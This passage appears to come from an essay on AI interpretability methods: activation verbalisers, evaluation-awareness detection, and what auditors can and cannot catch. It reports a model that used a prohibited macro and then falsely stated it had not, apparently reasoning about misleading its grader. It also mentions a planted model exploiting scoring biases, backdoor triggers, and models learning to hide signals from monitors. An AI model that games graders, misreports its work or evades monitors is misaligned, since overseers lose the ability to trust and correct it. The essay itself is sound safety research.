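The score does not depend on whether the descriptions are readable. The two copies could have ended up using a private code, and in some early runs the text turned into gibberish while the score rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on summaries of texts that another Claude model had written. This alone gave scores of about 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised them to between 0.6 and 0.8. To check for a hidden code, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The score fell only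 slightly, so most of the usable information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

When the researchers compared the descriptions with the original texts, they found false claims at a substantial rate, and more training did not reduce it. For example, a description might get the dynasty right but name a historical source that the text never mentioned. General themes were more reliable than specific details, as were claims that recurred at neighbouring positions. But this comparison can only check claims about the text, not claims about the model's thoughts, such as whether it was secretly thinking about its reward.

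Researchers have to test claims about the model's thinking indirectly. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to finish a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Descriptions of the model's activations at the end of that line already mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. About half the time, the model then ended its line with "mouse" or "house" instead.

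They also tested whether the descriptions reveal when a model suspects a test without saying so. They examined 50 positions in each conversation and counted the conversation as showing awareness if any description referred to a test. This happened in 4% of conversations from real programming work (two conversations, both about designing tests). The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 tests, and in seven of those the model never mentioned a test. It also tended to fall, as it should, when the researchers made the tests more realistic. But the method can miss awareness that the model states openly. On a blackmail test, it found less awareness than the model expressed, and even descriptions taken right next to the model's remarks about being tested did not mention a test.

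*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* concludes that such descriptions provide neither understanding nor safety. It is right that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given phrase, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves warn that the verbaliser might infer things that the activation doesn't contain. But a description can suggest a hypothesis that researchers check in another way. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that it had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian well before any obvious clue, so the researchers suspected faulty training data. They found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

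Fraser-Taliente and colleagues are more cautious about activation oracles, models that answer questions about activations. Simple changes in wording shifted the accuracy of the oracles they trained by up to 10%, and the oracles confidently made up explanations. A question such as "Does the model think the user is Russian?" also suggests a plausible answer, so a description that mentions Russian unprompted is better evidence.

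Both methods avoid several parts of the comprehensibility assumption. The verbaliser might be able to read information that isn't stored along directions, and nobody has to find a short description of the whole network. But people still have to understand the concepts, and the model has to be able to put them into words. The verbaliser could at best give a misleading paraphrase of an alien concept, and it might not have access to a familiar one. For example, a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, may be unable to describe the trigger even though other methods can detect it. Researchers also still need a way to recognise a correct description, and a good reconstruction score doesn't show that each claim in it is correct. The descriptions cover only what the model represents at one point in a text, not the steps that produced that representation.

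### Amodei's target for 2027

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He compared the eventual tool to a brain scan that would have a high probability of finding tendencies to deceive or seek power, ways around a model's safety training, and many other faults. He was less certain about the date than about eventually having such a tool, and said he would bet strongly on it within five to ten years. Anthropic had found about 30 million features in one medium-sized model, but he thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more.

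The target requires only that most serious problems leave traces that people can find and recognise, even if they don't understand most of the network. Reports since then support this for some problems. Anthropic used steering when it audited Sonnet 4.5, and verbal descriptions when it audited Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release. In one of Mythos Preview's training tasks, the instructions prohibited macros, which are small stored programs. The model used one anyway and added a line to its answer stating that it had not. The descriptions suggested that it was thinking about how to mislead the task's grader, which its written output never mentioned.

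But these are individual finds, so they don't show what share of problems the methods catch. Nobody has a complete list of a real model's problems, so researchers estimate the share by planting problems in a model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with the model that exploits a scoring system's biases, the one that suggested chocolate for a soup. AI agents that could read verbal descriptions of the model's activations discovered its underlying motive even without access to its training data. Dictionary features did not reliably help the agents.

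This is the closest of these results to Amodei's target, but it involves one planted problem, and the researchers knew where to look. They read activations from just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had located the relevant feature. Descriptions from a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the general motive behind them. Auditors of a new model would not know which layer to choose. They would also need many more planted problems to establish reliability. Even if they found 20 out of 20, their true success rate could plausibly be as low as 86% (0.86^20 is about 5%).

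Compute is another obstacle. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each position it describes, so using it on every position becomes impractical in conversations longer than roughly 10,000 tokens, which are common in audits. The target date has not passed, and these methods may improve quickly. So far they help auditors find some problems but are far from reliably detecting most of them.

### Matching the assumption to the use

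Assuming that neural networks are more comprehensible than they are wastes time in research. Google DeepMind's team believes its 2024 work on autoencoders would have gone much faster if it had tested them on practical tasks. In deployment, the same assumption can lead people to trust a model because they understand the parts they looked at.

Assuming too little is also harmful, but the harm is harder to see because mechanisms that researchers don't look for go unnoticed. Potts points out that the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, an alternative to transformers. Similarly, in the Sonnet 4.5 tests, researchers who only counted misbehaviour would have recorded 0%. One critic of the pragmatic turn asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict the practical value of their theories before developing them. Google DeepMind's team accepts that some researchers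 should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already prefer to. These choices matter because the field is small. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on pragmatic interpretability.

Researchers can limit both kinds of error by assuming only as much as a particular use requires. A monitor that flags suspicious requests needs a readable signal that reliably accompanies harmful requests, including new ones, but nobody needs to know why it does. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Among 100,000 requests, it would flag 95 harmful ones and 999 harmless ones. Fewer than one flag in ten would be correct, which is still useful if a slower check follows. The assumption becomes less safe if developers train the model to avoid being flagged,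 because the model may learn to hide the signal instead of behaving better. A commenter on Leo Gao's post regards this as the main limit on pragmatic methods.

Steering a model requires more, because the signal must influence behaviour, not just correlate with it. Researchers also have to know what else the direction changes, which they can measure on other tasks without understanding how the direction works.

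To explain a particular incident, researchers have to assume that people can understand its main cause. Gemini's conflicting instructions were such a cause. The explanation can leave out many small influences, as long as removing the main cause changes the behaviour as predicted. It doesn't have to apply to other models, and the Gemini explanation didn't apply to all of them.

Predicting how a model will behave in unfamiliar situations is much more demanding. Under new conditions, the main cause of a behaviour may matter less, and a small influence that researchers left out may become the main cause. Researchers therefore need an account whose intermediate steps match the network's, and they need to know under what conditions each step works. Gao's argument for deeper understanding is strongest here, but researchers still only need to understand the mechanisms that could affect the behaviour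 in question. That would require a version of weak Explanatory Optimism limited to one kind of behaviour, which they could test by predicting what the model will do in new situations.

A guarantee that nothing important was missed requires a claim about everything researchers have not explained. Meeting Amodei's target would not be enough, because a scan with an independent 90% chance of finding each of five serious problems would find all five only 59% of the time. Weak Explanatory Optimism would not be enough either, because it allows exceptions. People would have to understand everything important, as the strong form claims, and know that they did. The alternative is to prove a limit on how much harm the unexplained part could do, perhaps with algorithms that produce explanations nobody has to read. This approach assumes that such a proof exists and that someone can find it, instead of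 assuming that people can understand the whole network. So far, researchers have produced such proofs only for very small networks.
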